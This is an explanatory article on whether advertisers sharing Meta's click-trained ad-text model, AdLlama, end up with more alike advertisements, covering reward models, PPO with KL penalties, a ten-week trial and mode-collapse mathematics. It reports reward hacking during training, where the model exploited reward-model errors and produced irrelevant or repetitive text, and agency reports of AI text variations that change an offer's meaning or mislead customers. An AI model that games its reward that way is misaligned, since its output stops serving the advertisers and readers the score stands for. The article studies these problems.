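# Homogenization when many users share one outcome-optimized language model

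## What does it mean for many users to share one outcome-optimized model?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Some companies that sell online advertising now train such a model on records of which past advertisements people clicked, then offer it to their advertisers. Thousands of independent writers then use the same model. This could make their advertisements more alike, and that similarity could do harm, but neither is certain.

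Facebook's owner, Meta, runs a tool called Text Generation that suggests reworded versions of an advertisement a business types in. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bookshop that enters "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." The shop can run up to five versions, edit them, ask for more, or ignore them. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, some used AdLlama, a model trained on Facebook's click records to raise the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times an ad appeared. The rest used a model trained only to imitate chosen examples. If a second bookshop in another town enters a similar sentence, it gets its suggestions from the same model as the first.

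*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same task as Meta's, which is to maximize click-through rate and outperform the merchant's or platform's own text. How many businesses write with click-trained models is unclear. In July 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that over 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI creative tools, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI*. PPC Land gives 8 million for the first quarter of the year. Those counts include image tools, so the number using the text tool could be much smaller.

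An outcome-optimized model is trained to produce text that scores well on a measured result, such as clicks or sales. A shared generator is a model that many independent users use to produce their own content. AdLlama is both, but many models are only one. ChatGPT is a shared generator, but its training relied on people's judgments of its answers. A retailer could train a model on its own sales and keep it private. Most research on whether AI makes writing more alike has studied general-purpose assistants, so its findings may not apply to a model trained on clicks.

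### How a model learns to write for clicks

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "Spend your weekend with a new", it might give "book" 60 percent and "novel" 5 percent, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random choice is called sampling, and it is why the same request can produce different wording the second time.

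The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. AdLlama has about seven billion of them. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This produces a base model, which continues text, and that is not quite the same as answering a request. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B adds George W. Bush and then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

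Post-training adapts a base model to a use. The simplest method trains the model to imitate chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own texts, and each receives a score called the reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring texts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. For a general assistant, the score often comes from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's choices between two answers. Jiang and colleagues also used a reward model, but trained it on past advertisements that differed only in their text, treating the version with the higher click-through rate as the preferred one.

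Every user of the tool works with the same weights, so any change training makes to them affects the bookshop, the gym and the plumber alike. Kreminski (2025), in *Endless Forms Most Similar*, argues that only the information in the user's prompt and the random numbers used in sampling can make their texts differ. Everything else in the output comes from the model. The argument is strongest when a short prompt yields a long text, such as a thousand-word story from a one-line request about a cat pirate. An advertiser who submits a finished sentence and gets back another of similar length has supplied far more of the content.

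### More alike than what?

Homogenization is an increase in the similarity of content across a group of producers, relative to a stated baseline. The baseline is needed because some similarity has other causes. Two bookshops' advertisements both mention books, for example, but they would have done so in 1950, before language models existed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) write in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that "homogeneity is a comparative property", meaning that how homogeneous answers seem depends on what they are compared with. They re-examined the claim, by a different Jiang and colleagues (2025), that general-purpose models converge on the same answers to open-ended questions. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, answers to unrelated prompts typically score about 0.11, so any two answers to the same prompt look very similar by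 comparison. But answers to the same prompt that express different ideas already score around 0.7. Some excess similarity remained even against this stricter baseline, with the original study's pairs passing a threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

For an advertising tool, the natural comparison is with what the same businesses would have written unaided. Kreminski defines homogenization this way, and *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) used this comparison in an experiment where people wrote essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback. A platform choosing which model to install would rather compare the new model with the one it replaces. The two comparisons can give different results, because a click-trained model might produce more varied advertisements than its predecessor and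 still leave businesses sounding more alike than they would with no tool. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), most of the earlier studies it reviews compare AI-only text with human-only text, and neither matches what advertisers produce when they pick and edit suggestions.

Whether writing appears more homogeneous can also depend on which groups are compared. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) measured similarity within Indian writers, within American writers, and between the two groups. Among advertisers, bookshops' ads might become more alike, and so might gyms' ads, while the two trades' ads stayed as different from each other as before.

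Texts can be alike in wording, style, idea or topic. The bookshop advertisements "Looking for your next great read? Visit us today" and "Need a new novel? Drop in this weekend" share no words, but they have the same idea and the same style, a question followed by an invitation. A gym's "Looking for your next great workout? Visit us today" shares the first advertisement's wording and style but not its topic. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites separate studies of convergence in wording and meaning, in viewpoint and in cultural style. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) divides the field into language, perspective and reasoning. Results at one level do not guarantee results at another. In the essay experiment, InstructGPT users wrote significantly more similar essays than solo writers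 on eight of ten topics when whole texts were compared, but on six of ten when only the key points were.

### Variety within a user and variety between users

A platform that counts the different advertisements its tool produces could find many and still miss that every business is getting the same mixture. Information theory offers a way to distinguish the overall variety of advertisements from the differences between businesses.

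Let X be the input that a user gives the model and Y the text that comes back. The entropy of Y measures how uncertain the text is before anyone sees it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of the text y, and the sum runs over all possible texts. The unit is the bit. A text that is certain has an entropy of 0, two equally likely texts give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the input. It measures within-user variety: how much the outputs differ when one user gives the same input repeatedly. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing the input reduces the uncertainty, and it measures between-user variety. The two parts add up exactly:

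H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y)

Suppose a bookshop, a gym, a bakery and a plumber use the tool equally often, each always with its own input, and the tool has only four framings: a question, a discount, a customer's story and a deadline. Let Y be the framing alone.

| What the tool returns | Total variety | Within-user variety | Between-user variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different framing for each business, always the same one | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
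| One of the four framings at random, for every business | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The question, for every business | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Half the time the business's own framing, half the time the question | 1.55 bits | 0.75 bits | 0.80 bits |

Fixed and random framings both give a total of 2 bits, but from different sources. If each business has a fixed framing, anyone who knows the business knows the framing, so all 2 bits come from the users. If framings are random, knowing the business doesn't help predict the framing, and all 2 bits come from sampling. A reader who sees one advertisement from each of the four businesses would always see four different framings if they are fixed. If they are random, the reader would see about 2.7 on average, and all four less than one time in ten.

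The mixed case is probably more realistic. The bookshop's own framing is the question, so it gets the question every time. The other three businesses are each equally likely to get their own framing or the question, which is 1 bit of variation each. The average within users is therefore 0.75 bits. Overall, the question appears five times in eight and each other framing once in eight, so the total is 1.55 bits, of which 0.80 is between users.

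*Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) applies the same identity to prompted models, computing the entropies from how similar the outputs are to one another. The researchers generated two sets of pictures of a dog and a bird. One set showed many breeds under similar prompts, and the other showed the same two animals in many scenes because the prompts asked for different scenes. Standard diversity scores rated the set with many scenes higher. Once the score took account of the prompts, the set with many breeds scored higher because its variety came from the model.

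High between-user mutual information shows that the text depends on the input, but that dependence may be useless to the user. A tool that assigned framings by the alphabetical order of business names would also score 2 bits. If Y were the full text, almost any tool would show large between-user variety, because bookshops mention books and plumbers mention pipes. A harder test is whether outputs vary among users who want the same thing. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, observes that such users can phrase their requests in many ways, so it is not obvious why one tool should give them similar answers. His hypothesis is that, for a fixed intent, rewording the prompt changes the output much less than switching to another tool. His evidence comes from general-purpose models, mostly playing a word game.

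All of this describes what the tool displays, but each business still chooses which version to use. A tool that picks framings at random may eventually show every business all four. If the bookshop always chooses the question framing and the plumber always chooses the discount framing, their choices turn within-user variety into between-user variety. Meta's delivery system then selects again, based on clicks, by favoring whichever of an advertiser's versions performs best.

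### Similar texts, similar results, shared failures

People who worry about shared models often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that texts become alike. The second is that results become alike, meaning that the click-through rates of different businesses move closer together. The third is that failures become correlated, so that businesses fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

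Similar texts don't necessarily produce similar results. Two bookshops can run the same ad text, and the one with the better photograph may get three times the clicks. A tool could also write quite different ads for strong and weak advertisers and bring the weak ones' results up to those of the strong ones. Jiang and colleagues report that AdLlama raised advertisers' average click-through rate from roughly 3.1 to 3.3 percent, but this average doesn't show whether the gap between businesses narrowed, widened or stayed the same.

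To see the effect of correlated failure, suppose that 100 businesses each have an advertisement that fails one day in ten. If the failures are independent, about ten advertisements fail on a typical day, and in practice all 100 never fail on the same day. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all 100 fail together one day in ten and none fail on the other days. A business can't tell the two cases apart from its own record. Failures can be correlated even when the texts differ. For example, a model that misunderstands the law on health claims can put unlawful ones into differently worded advertisements for a gym, a bakery and a pharmacy. Raghavan notes that theoretical work on monoculture, the dependence of many decision-makers or producers on the same model, has mostly concerned correlated errors of this sort.

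Audiences may mind if texts become alike. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats convergence as the main failure in creative writing and open-ended conversation, where people want novelty. It is less clear that people scrolling past advertisements want it too. Sourati and colleagues see a further loss, since variation in language carries signs of who is speaking and variation in perspective helps groups solve problems. Producers have a commercial reason to care. Raghavan likens them to players of Scattergories, where an answer scores only if nobody else gives it, so a chatbot that suggests "salmon" to everyone for a fish beginning with S helps no one. In some markets producers gain by matching each other, and his model leaves those out. Jiang and colleagues say that the diversity of advertisements on the platform is important to its users' experience, and leave the problem to future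 work.

If advertisements became alike, audiences might never notice. An inexperienced shop would compete better, and a business that had paid for a good copywriter would lose some of its advantage. The platform would have fewer weak advertisements to show, but also less information for ranking advertisements.

Correlated failure looks worse for the platform than for an individual advertiser. A business whose ads fail one day in ten may not care whether its rivals' ads fail on the same day, and might even prefer it. The platform earns money from all of them, so if they all fail together, it takes the whole loss at once and its audience sees the same unlawful health claim from the gym, the bakery and the pharmacy.

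## How does a platform train a writing model on clicks?

Advertising platforms record how people respond to every ad they show, and researchers used such records to train writing models before Meta built AdLlama. The 2023 survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* describes reinforcement learning as a widely used way to improve an ad's measured performance. It also covers 2020 work in which Mishra and colleagues paired ads from the same ad group whose click-through rates differed by more than 10 percent, then trained a model to turn the text with the lower rate into the text with the higher rate.

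AdLlama applies a similar idea to a large language model and millions of old advertisements. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, call their method reinforcement learning with performance feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which of two texts will get the higher click-through rate, then train the writing model to produce texts that the reward model scores highly.

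### The tool before click training

Fortune (2023) reported in October that Meta would offer text variations to all its American advertisers by the following year. Meta released the first Text Generation model that November, which Jiang and colleagues call Imitation LLM v1. It was a version of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's conversational model, with seven billion weights.

To train the smaller model, Meta first had a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model rewrite existing advertisements under instructions such as "make actionable", "empathize" and "pose as a question". The smaller model then learned to produce each rewrite from the original. This kind of imitation, called supervised fine-tuning, does not depend on whether anyone would click on the result.

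Imitation LLM v2 added rewrites by human contractors, who worked from similar instructions. Jiang and colleagues report, without giving measurements, that the machine-written examples tended to be more creative but contained more invented details, while the human ones were often better written but could lack diversity. The contractors were following a short list of instructions, so thousands of business owners describing their own shops might write very differently.

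The second imitation model was both AdLlama's starting point and the model it was compared with in the trial. Many advertisers shared it too, and it had been trained partly on another model's writing. If it already wrote much the same few kinds of sentence for bookshops and gyms, AdLlama started out doing the same.

### From old advertisements to a reward model

An ad's click-through rate depends on the photograph, the product and the audience as well as the words. If Meta had simply trained on the texts with the highest rates, the model might have learned that restaurants get more clicks than estate agents, which wouldn't help it write a better ad for an estate agent.

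Meta already had a tool, Multiple Text Optimization, that lets advertisers submit several versions of the text for one advertisement. Meta's system tests them to find the one that engages people most, while the image, title and targeting stay the same. Jiang and colleagues took two such versions at a time and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times each. This gave them about 7 million preference pairs of human-written texts.

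They also tried training a reward model to predict each text's click-through rate directly. It was worse at ranking similar texts, which is what the writing model needs. When the bookshop asks for a rewrite, the goal is to find which of several sentences about books will do better, and accurately predicting the general click-through rate for bookshops doesn't help with that.

The reward model gives each text a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of ranking things from pairwise contests, turns two scores into a probability. For texts y₁ and y₂ written for the same prompt x:

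P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Suppose the model scores one bookshop text at 1.2 and another at 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the formula gives the first text a 62 percent chance of having the higher click-through rate. Equal scores give 50 percent. The result depends only on the difference, so scores of 11.2 and 10.7 would also give 62 percent.

Training starts with poor scores and corrects them. For each pair, the training program computes the probability that the model gave to the actual winner, then takes the negative logarithm as the loss:

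loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

If the first bookshop text won, the loss is 0.47. If it lost, the loss is 0.97, because the reward model had given the actual winner only a 38 percent chance. The program adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

Each pair comes from one advertiser, but a single reward model learns from all of the pairs. If opening with a question often wins for gyms, the model may also give a higher score to a bookshop ad that opens with one, even if bookshop customers dislike questions. This need not happen, because the model can use the prompt and the text to distinguish the two trades. The paper doesn't examine how often it does.

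On pairs it had not seen in training, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Noise in the labels limits how high this score can go. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1 and 3.3 percent, and each has the minimum 2,000 impressions. The expected clicks are 62 and 66. Chance would put the weaker text ahead more than a third of the time, so even someone who knew the true rates would pick the winner only about 64 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues set a minimum number of impressions but mention no minimum gap between the two rates, whereas Mishra and colleagues required a gap of at least 10 percent.

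The pairs also may not test wording alone, because Meta's delivery system chooses who sees each version. Two texts with identical targeting may still reach different people. Jiang and colleagues say they can attribute the difference in clicks directly to the text because the ads are otherwise identical. Elsewhere they describe the click-through rate as a summary of how an ad fares with both the delivery system and Facebook's users, which seems more accurate.

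Clicks are also a stand-in for sales, which are what most advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues chose clicks because purchases are much rarer and so give a noisier signal. Other developers have chosen differently. *RELATE* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Baidu that is trained on a conversion rate combined with rewards for quality and diversity.

### Training the writer

The second stage begins with Imitation LLM v2 and about 5.5 million advertisements. The writing model produces a text from a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the writing model's weights to make texts with higher-than-expected scores more probable. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how much one update can change the model. This stage uses the reward model's scores in place of clicks from Facebook users.

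PPO tries to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts x and the texts y that the model writes for them:

r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)) − α · length(y)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, the model before reward training. The first term is the text's predicted performance. The numbers β and α set the size of the two penalties, and Jiang and colleagues don't report either value.

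The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a prompt x it is:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The sum runs over all possible texts. The divergence is zero if the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on texts that the reference model rarely produces.

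Suppose again that the reference model uses each of only four framings a quarter of the time. If training raises the share of questions to 70 percent and leaves 10 percent for each of the other framings, the divergence is 0.45, using natural logarithms. If the model always asks a question, the divergence is 1.39. If β is 0.2 and questions score 0.5 higher than the other framings, going from 70 percent to 100 percent would add 0.15 to the average reward but 0.19 to the penalty. The model would therefore favor questions without using them every time, and how often it used them would depend on β.

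Training includes the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for texts fairly similar to those it was trained on. Preserving variety is at most a side effect. If 90 percent of the reference model's texts already contained a question, the same penalty would help keep that share high.

The third term subtracts a fixed amount, α, for every token. Jiang and colleagues added it because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long. They don't explain why, but the most likely reason is that the reward model gave longer texts higher scores. Suppose a 60-token text scores 1.2, a 25-token text scores 1.0, and α is 0.01. The penalty lowers the long text's score to 0.60 and the short one's to 0.75, so training now favors the short one. The penalty per token is the same for every advertiser, whether the ad is selling a novel or explaining a mortgage.

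Even with these penalties, PPO could keep raising the reward model's score, but after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to reward hacking, in which training exploits errors in the reward model instead of improving what the score is meant to measure. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgments to choose a version of the model from before the decline.

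Those checks test the quality of each text, so a sentence that scored well and read well would pass both even if every other bookshop had received nearly the same one.

### The trial on Facebook

Meta ran the trial from 16 February to 25 April 2024 and randomly assigned each of the 34,849 American advertisers to either Imitation LLM v2 or AdLlama. Jiang and colleagues compared how the two groups' advertisements performed in Facebook's mobile feed. They counted only direct-response advertisements, which seek an action such as a click, a purchase or a sign-up.

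| Outcome | Imitation LLM v2 | AdLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | 17,632 | 17,217 |
| Click-through rate, adjusted for differences between advertisers | about 3.1% | about 3.3% |
| Click-through rate, total clicks divided by total impressions | 3.04% | 3.44% |
| Text variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 |

The main result is a 6.7 percent relative increase in click-through rate, after adjusting for factors such as each advertiser's past click-through rate, trade and budget. The p-value is 0.0296, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about three times in a hundred if the two models performed equally well. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 13 percent. Without adjustment, the increase in clicks per impression is about 13 percent. Jiang and colleagues emphasize the adjusted figure, and several other regression models gave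 similar results. AdLlama probably did get more clicks, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Both calculations also give more weight to advertisers with more impressions, so the 6.7 percent may not describe what happened to an advertiser with few impressions, such as a small bookshop.

Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more text variations but about the same number of advertisements, so each advertisement had more versions. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions more. More versions also give Meta's delivery system more options when it selects the best performer, so some of the extra clicks could have come from the number of texts rather than their quality. The trial doesn't separate these two effects.

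In this version of the tool, the public saw a suggestion only if the advertiser selected it, with or without edits. Advertisers could also use a suggestion's idea in a new text of their own. The trial counted every direct-response advertisement that advertisers created during the ten weeks, including any written without the model's help. It therefore estimates the effect of offering advertisers AdLlama, which Meta needed to know to decide whether to launch it. The effect of the sentences AdLlama wrote could be larger.

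Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether different businesses' advertisements became more alike. The increase in variations per advertiser doesn't rule this out, because 17,000 businesses could each run three more versions of the same few sentences. Meta could check this with the roughly 640,000 variations from the trial. It could compare the texts of pairs of bookshops within each group and see whether the AdLlama pairs were more similar.

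Both groups used a shared generator, so even that analysis would show only whether click training made the businesses' ads more similar. Testing whether the ads would have differed more without the tool would have required a third group of advertisers writing unaided. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* uses human-written text as a baseline for clicks, but not for similarity.

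Meta's archive is a partial substitute for the missing group. The 7 million pairs came from people writing without Text Generation, so Meta could check whether later texts are more similar to one another than those were. But seasons, products and the mix of advertisers also change over time, and Meta could easily mistake their effects for the model's.

Jiang and colleagues include the diversity of advertisements on the platform among their paper's limitations, and suggest that there may be a trade-off between performance and creativity in advertisements. They add that the model's ability to follow an advertiser's instructions, such as keeping a particular tone, also needs attention. Two bookshops can differ in tone, so a model that handled it badly would harm variety as well as the shop. AdLlama's training also did not account for whether advertisers would choose a text, and Jiang and colleagues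 propose weighting the click-through rate by the likelihood that they would.

The last limitation is that AdLlama learned from one batch of historical data, which included no results from its own advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating the training with results from model-written advertisements, which would help the model keep up with trends and perhaps discover new ones. Each new model would then learn partly from the previous model's writing.

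### Meta's tools in late 2026

It is unclear how closely Meta's current text tool resembles AdLlama. According to Social Media Today, in June 2026 Meta announced enhanced text generation, which produces options for headlines and captions. It also began offering selected advertisers a tool that uses the performance of their existing advertisements to generate new ones, then tests them. On its July earnings call, Meta (2026) said this turns "real performance signals" into an advertiser's next creative decision while preserving the brand's identity and tone.

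The new tool could reduce sameness because it draws on a business's previous advertisements and posts, whereas AdLlama worked from the text an advertiser typed in. PPC Land adds that the tool suggests different message angles based on past performance and Meta's understanding of the business. Two bookshops with different histories would give the model different material, even if they typed the same request. But the tool also includes notes on how people are responding to advertisements across each of Meta's apps, which could lead both shops toward similar advertisements.

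Meta has kept adding to its AI advertising tools. In October, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta was testing creative-insight features and better conversational guidance for advertisers. Two days later, *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (MediaPost, 2026) described Ads Creative Studio, which lets marketers make several versions of one video and add captions or other text.

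According to PPC Land (2026), 8 million advertisers used at least one of the creative tools in early 2026, twice as many as at the end of 2024. But video features drove much of the increase in the first quarter, and Meta said in July that use of image generation had more than doubled in three months, so use of the text tool may have grown much more slowly.

Default settings may affect how much of the model's writing reaches the public. Meta calls its automated advertising features Advantage+. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Advantage+* that these features replace an advertiser's choice, while the plain "Advantage" features only widen it. At the second quarter's rate, Advantage+ products had reached annual revenue of over $75 billion, nearly a third of Meta's advertising revenue. Much of that comes from automating audiences, budgets and placements, which an advertiser can use while writing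 every word by hand.

Agencies complain that Meta makes the choice for them in creative work. Susan Harangi of Edge Marketing said that some enhancements apply automatically unless the agency opts out, and that some later appeared on advertisements launched before the features existed (Gray, 2026, *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*). Her agency disables most of them. Marketing Brew (2026) reported in April that one agency found the features turned back on when it duplicated approved advertisements. The clothing brand Snag Tights complained that Meta had spent part of the brand's budget testing AI-generated content it didn't want.

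Most of these complaints seem to be about images, but some are about text. Ori Gold of the agency Bench Media told Gray that common problems include text variations that change the meaning of an offer. Gold also warned that a variation may get more clicks "while still being wrong for the brand or misleading to the customer". A reward model trained only on clicks would score such a text highly. In the 2024 trial, advertisers had to select the text before anyone saw it, so they had a chance to catch the mistake, but if a change goes live by default, someone has to notice it afterwards.

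Even the critics use some of the tools, and a handful of interviews is not enough evidence that agencies in general are abandoning them. Harangi's agency tested an AI-generated background for an online shop. Over a month, the AI version made five sales and the original made none. But the AI version had also received twice the spending, so the test doesn't support a broad conclusion, and Harangi drew none. Gold is making more use of Meta's tools to decide who sees which approved advertisement, while keeping tight human control over what the advertisements say.

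If agencies do opt out more often than small businesses, the tools' remaining users will be the advertisers with the least copy of their own. A national brand's agency can write a hundred texts and switch the suggestions off, but a plumber with no marketing staff is more likely to use what the tool offers. Facebook advertisements as a whole could then look reasonably varied while plumbers' advertisements grew more alike.

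Meta wants to automate more of the process. An earlier April article by Marketing Brew (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that fully automated advertisements could arrive by the end of 2026, although the media buyers it interviewed expected them much later. The bookshop in Meta's example typed its own text, but with full automation it might not type anything. More of what distinguishes its advertisement from other bookshops' would then have to come from whatever else Meta knows about the shop.

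## Why would training for average results make texts more alike?

AdLlama's training scores each ad separately. An ad earns the same reward whether one bookshop uses it or a thousand do, so the training doesn't directly encourage or discourage similarity between businesses' ads. The ads may still become more alike, to a degree that depends on how strong the KL penalty is and whether the same kinds of text score well for everyone.

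Mode collapse is an extreme case of this, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few high-scoring forms while other acceptable forms become rare. Most of the theory comes from work on general-purpose assistants, mathematical problem-solvers and image generators, but its formulas apply to any reward, including predicted clicks.

### What the KL penalty permits

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) observes that training on reward alone unavoidably makes a model's distribution collapse. If one text scores higher than every other, a model earns the highest average reward by writing it every time. A KL penalty discourages this by lowering the reward as the model's distribution moves away from the original model's.

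For a single prompt x, training with the penalty tries to maximize:

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The symbols are the same as in AdLlama's objective, with its charge for length included in r. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one text to another can't improve the total, so the gain from adding a little probability must be the same for every text. Calculus gives that gain as r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives the best possible model:

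π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The expression exp(z) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that there is only one such maximum. A real training run only approximates it, because the run stops after a limited number of steps and a network can't adjust each text's probability separately.

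Dividing the probability of a text A by that of a text B removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

The reward gap is divided by β and then exponentiated, so a small β turns a small gap into a large ratio. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and A scores 0.1 higher. A becomes 1.1 times as likely as B if β is 1, 2.7 times as likely if β is 0.1, and 148 times as likely if β is 0.02. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that A becomes more than 10^43 times as likely if β is 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. They conclude that a model with narrow output is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set, so better optimization wouldn't make the output more varied.

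### Two businesses and five framings

Suppose the reference model uses five framings equally often, and the rewards for a bookshop's advertisement are as follows. With β at 0.1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Framing | Reward | Before training | exp(r/β) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.5 | 20% | 148.4 | 64% |
| Discount | 0.4 | 20% | 54.6 | 23% |
| Customer's story | 0.3 | 20% | 20.1 | 9% |
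| Deadline | 0.2 | 20% | 7.4 | 3% |
| Joke | 0.1 | 20% | 2.7 | 1% |

Suppose a gym has the same rewards and each business takes one suggestion. The chance that both get a question is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 40 percent. Adding the chances for the other four framings gives a 47 percent chance that the two businesses match, compared with 20 percent before training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) calls this sum of squared probabilities the collision probability and uses it to compare a model's variety with that of human writers.

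A plumber's customers might respond in the opposite way, so that jokes score 0.5, deadlines 0.4 and so on down to questions at 0.1. The plumber then gets a joke 64 percent of the time and a question 1 percent of the time. The chance that the bookshop's and plumber's advertisements match falls from 20 percent to about 4 percent, so the same model with the same penalty has made them less alike.

The effect of β depends on which pair of businesses is involved:

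| β | Share of the best framing | Chance of a match, same ranking | Chance of a match, reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 47% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 76% | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 99% | almost 0 |

Stronger optimization therefore makes texts more alike among users for whom the reward ranks texts similarly, and less alike among users for whom it ranks them differently. Without knowing AdLlama's β or how much its rankings vary between trades, we can't use the formula to predict which effect was larger on Facebook.

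Before training, the framings have 2.32 bits of entropy, all of it within users. Training with β at 0.1 lowers within-user entropy to 1.44 bits, whichever ranking a business has. If every business shares one ranking, that is the total. If half have the reversed ranking, differences between users add 0.69 bits, for a total of 2.13. Even in this evenly divided population, two businesses picked at random use the same framing 25 percent of the time, slightly more often than before training.

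### What gives everyone the same ranking

A platform's audiences differ, but a reward model trained on overall click-through rates learns an average. Suppose 60 percent of people click on ads that ask questions 4 percent of the time and ads that offer discounts 2 percent of the time, while the other 40 percent do the reverse. Overall, questions get a rate of 3.2 percent and discounts 2.8 percent. A reward model that can't distinguish between the audiences will score questions higher everywhere, and training with a small β will then turn most ads into questions. A bookshop whose customers mostly belong to the smaller group will get the same kind of ad as its competitors, even though discounts would get it more clicks.

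*One Size, Many Fits* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in advertising images on a large shopping platform. Preferences differed mainly between men and women for smartphone images, and mainly between young and old for shoe images. Some groups ranked the same options in reverse order. For example, one group preferred a natural scene behind a shoe, while another preferred a sports field. Training on the overall click-through rate hides these conflicts. When the researchers gave the model information about each group, it could produce different images for different groups.

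Averaging can also promote a compromise that few people like best. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on the pooled choices of people with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. Suppose 40 percent of people rank a question first, a story second and a discount third, and another 40 percent rank them in the opposite order. The remaining 20 percent put the story first, then the question, then the discount. The story averages 1.2 points, the question 1.0 and the discount 0.8, so the story wins even though only 20 percent of people rank it first. A shared model with a small β would write stories for nearly everyone.

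Unusual texts are also at a disadvantage because training samples few of them. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyze a simple case in which every text's estimated reward starts at zero and rises to one only if the text is correct and appears in the samples. A framing that the reference model uses one time in ten will almost certainly appear in 100 samples. One that it uses one time in a thousand has about a 10 percent chance of appearing, so an excellent but rare framing will usually keep its estimate of zero.

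Click training is somewhat different, because a reward model can estimate a score for a text unlike any it has seen. A plumber's advertisement written as a limerick might score too low or too high. If the errors were random, they wouldn't consistently favor ordinary texts. But the writing model rarely produces limericks, so a good one is unlikely to turn up during training, and the KL penalty discourages large moves toward limericks even if their scores are high.

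A reward model's errors are more likely to create a common ranking when they recur across many texts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that reward models for general assistants rely too heavily on surface features, and traces this to patterns in their training data. Training on their scores then magnifies the error. Suppose a click reward model scores texts with exclamation marks 0.1 too high for every trade. With β at 0.1, training raises the odds of a text having exclamation marks to 2.7 times what they should be, for the bookshop, the gym and the plumber alike. AdLlama's reward model may have overrated length in the same way.

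People may also prefer text that seems familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and they link it to psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily processed statements more favorably. They model a person's judgment as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + noise

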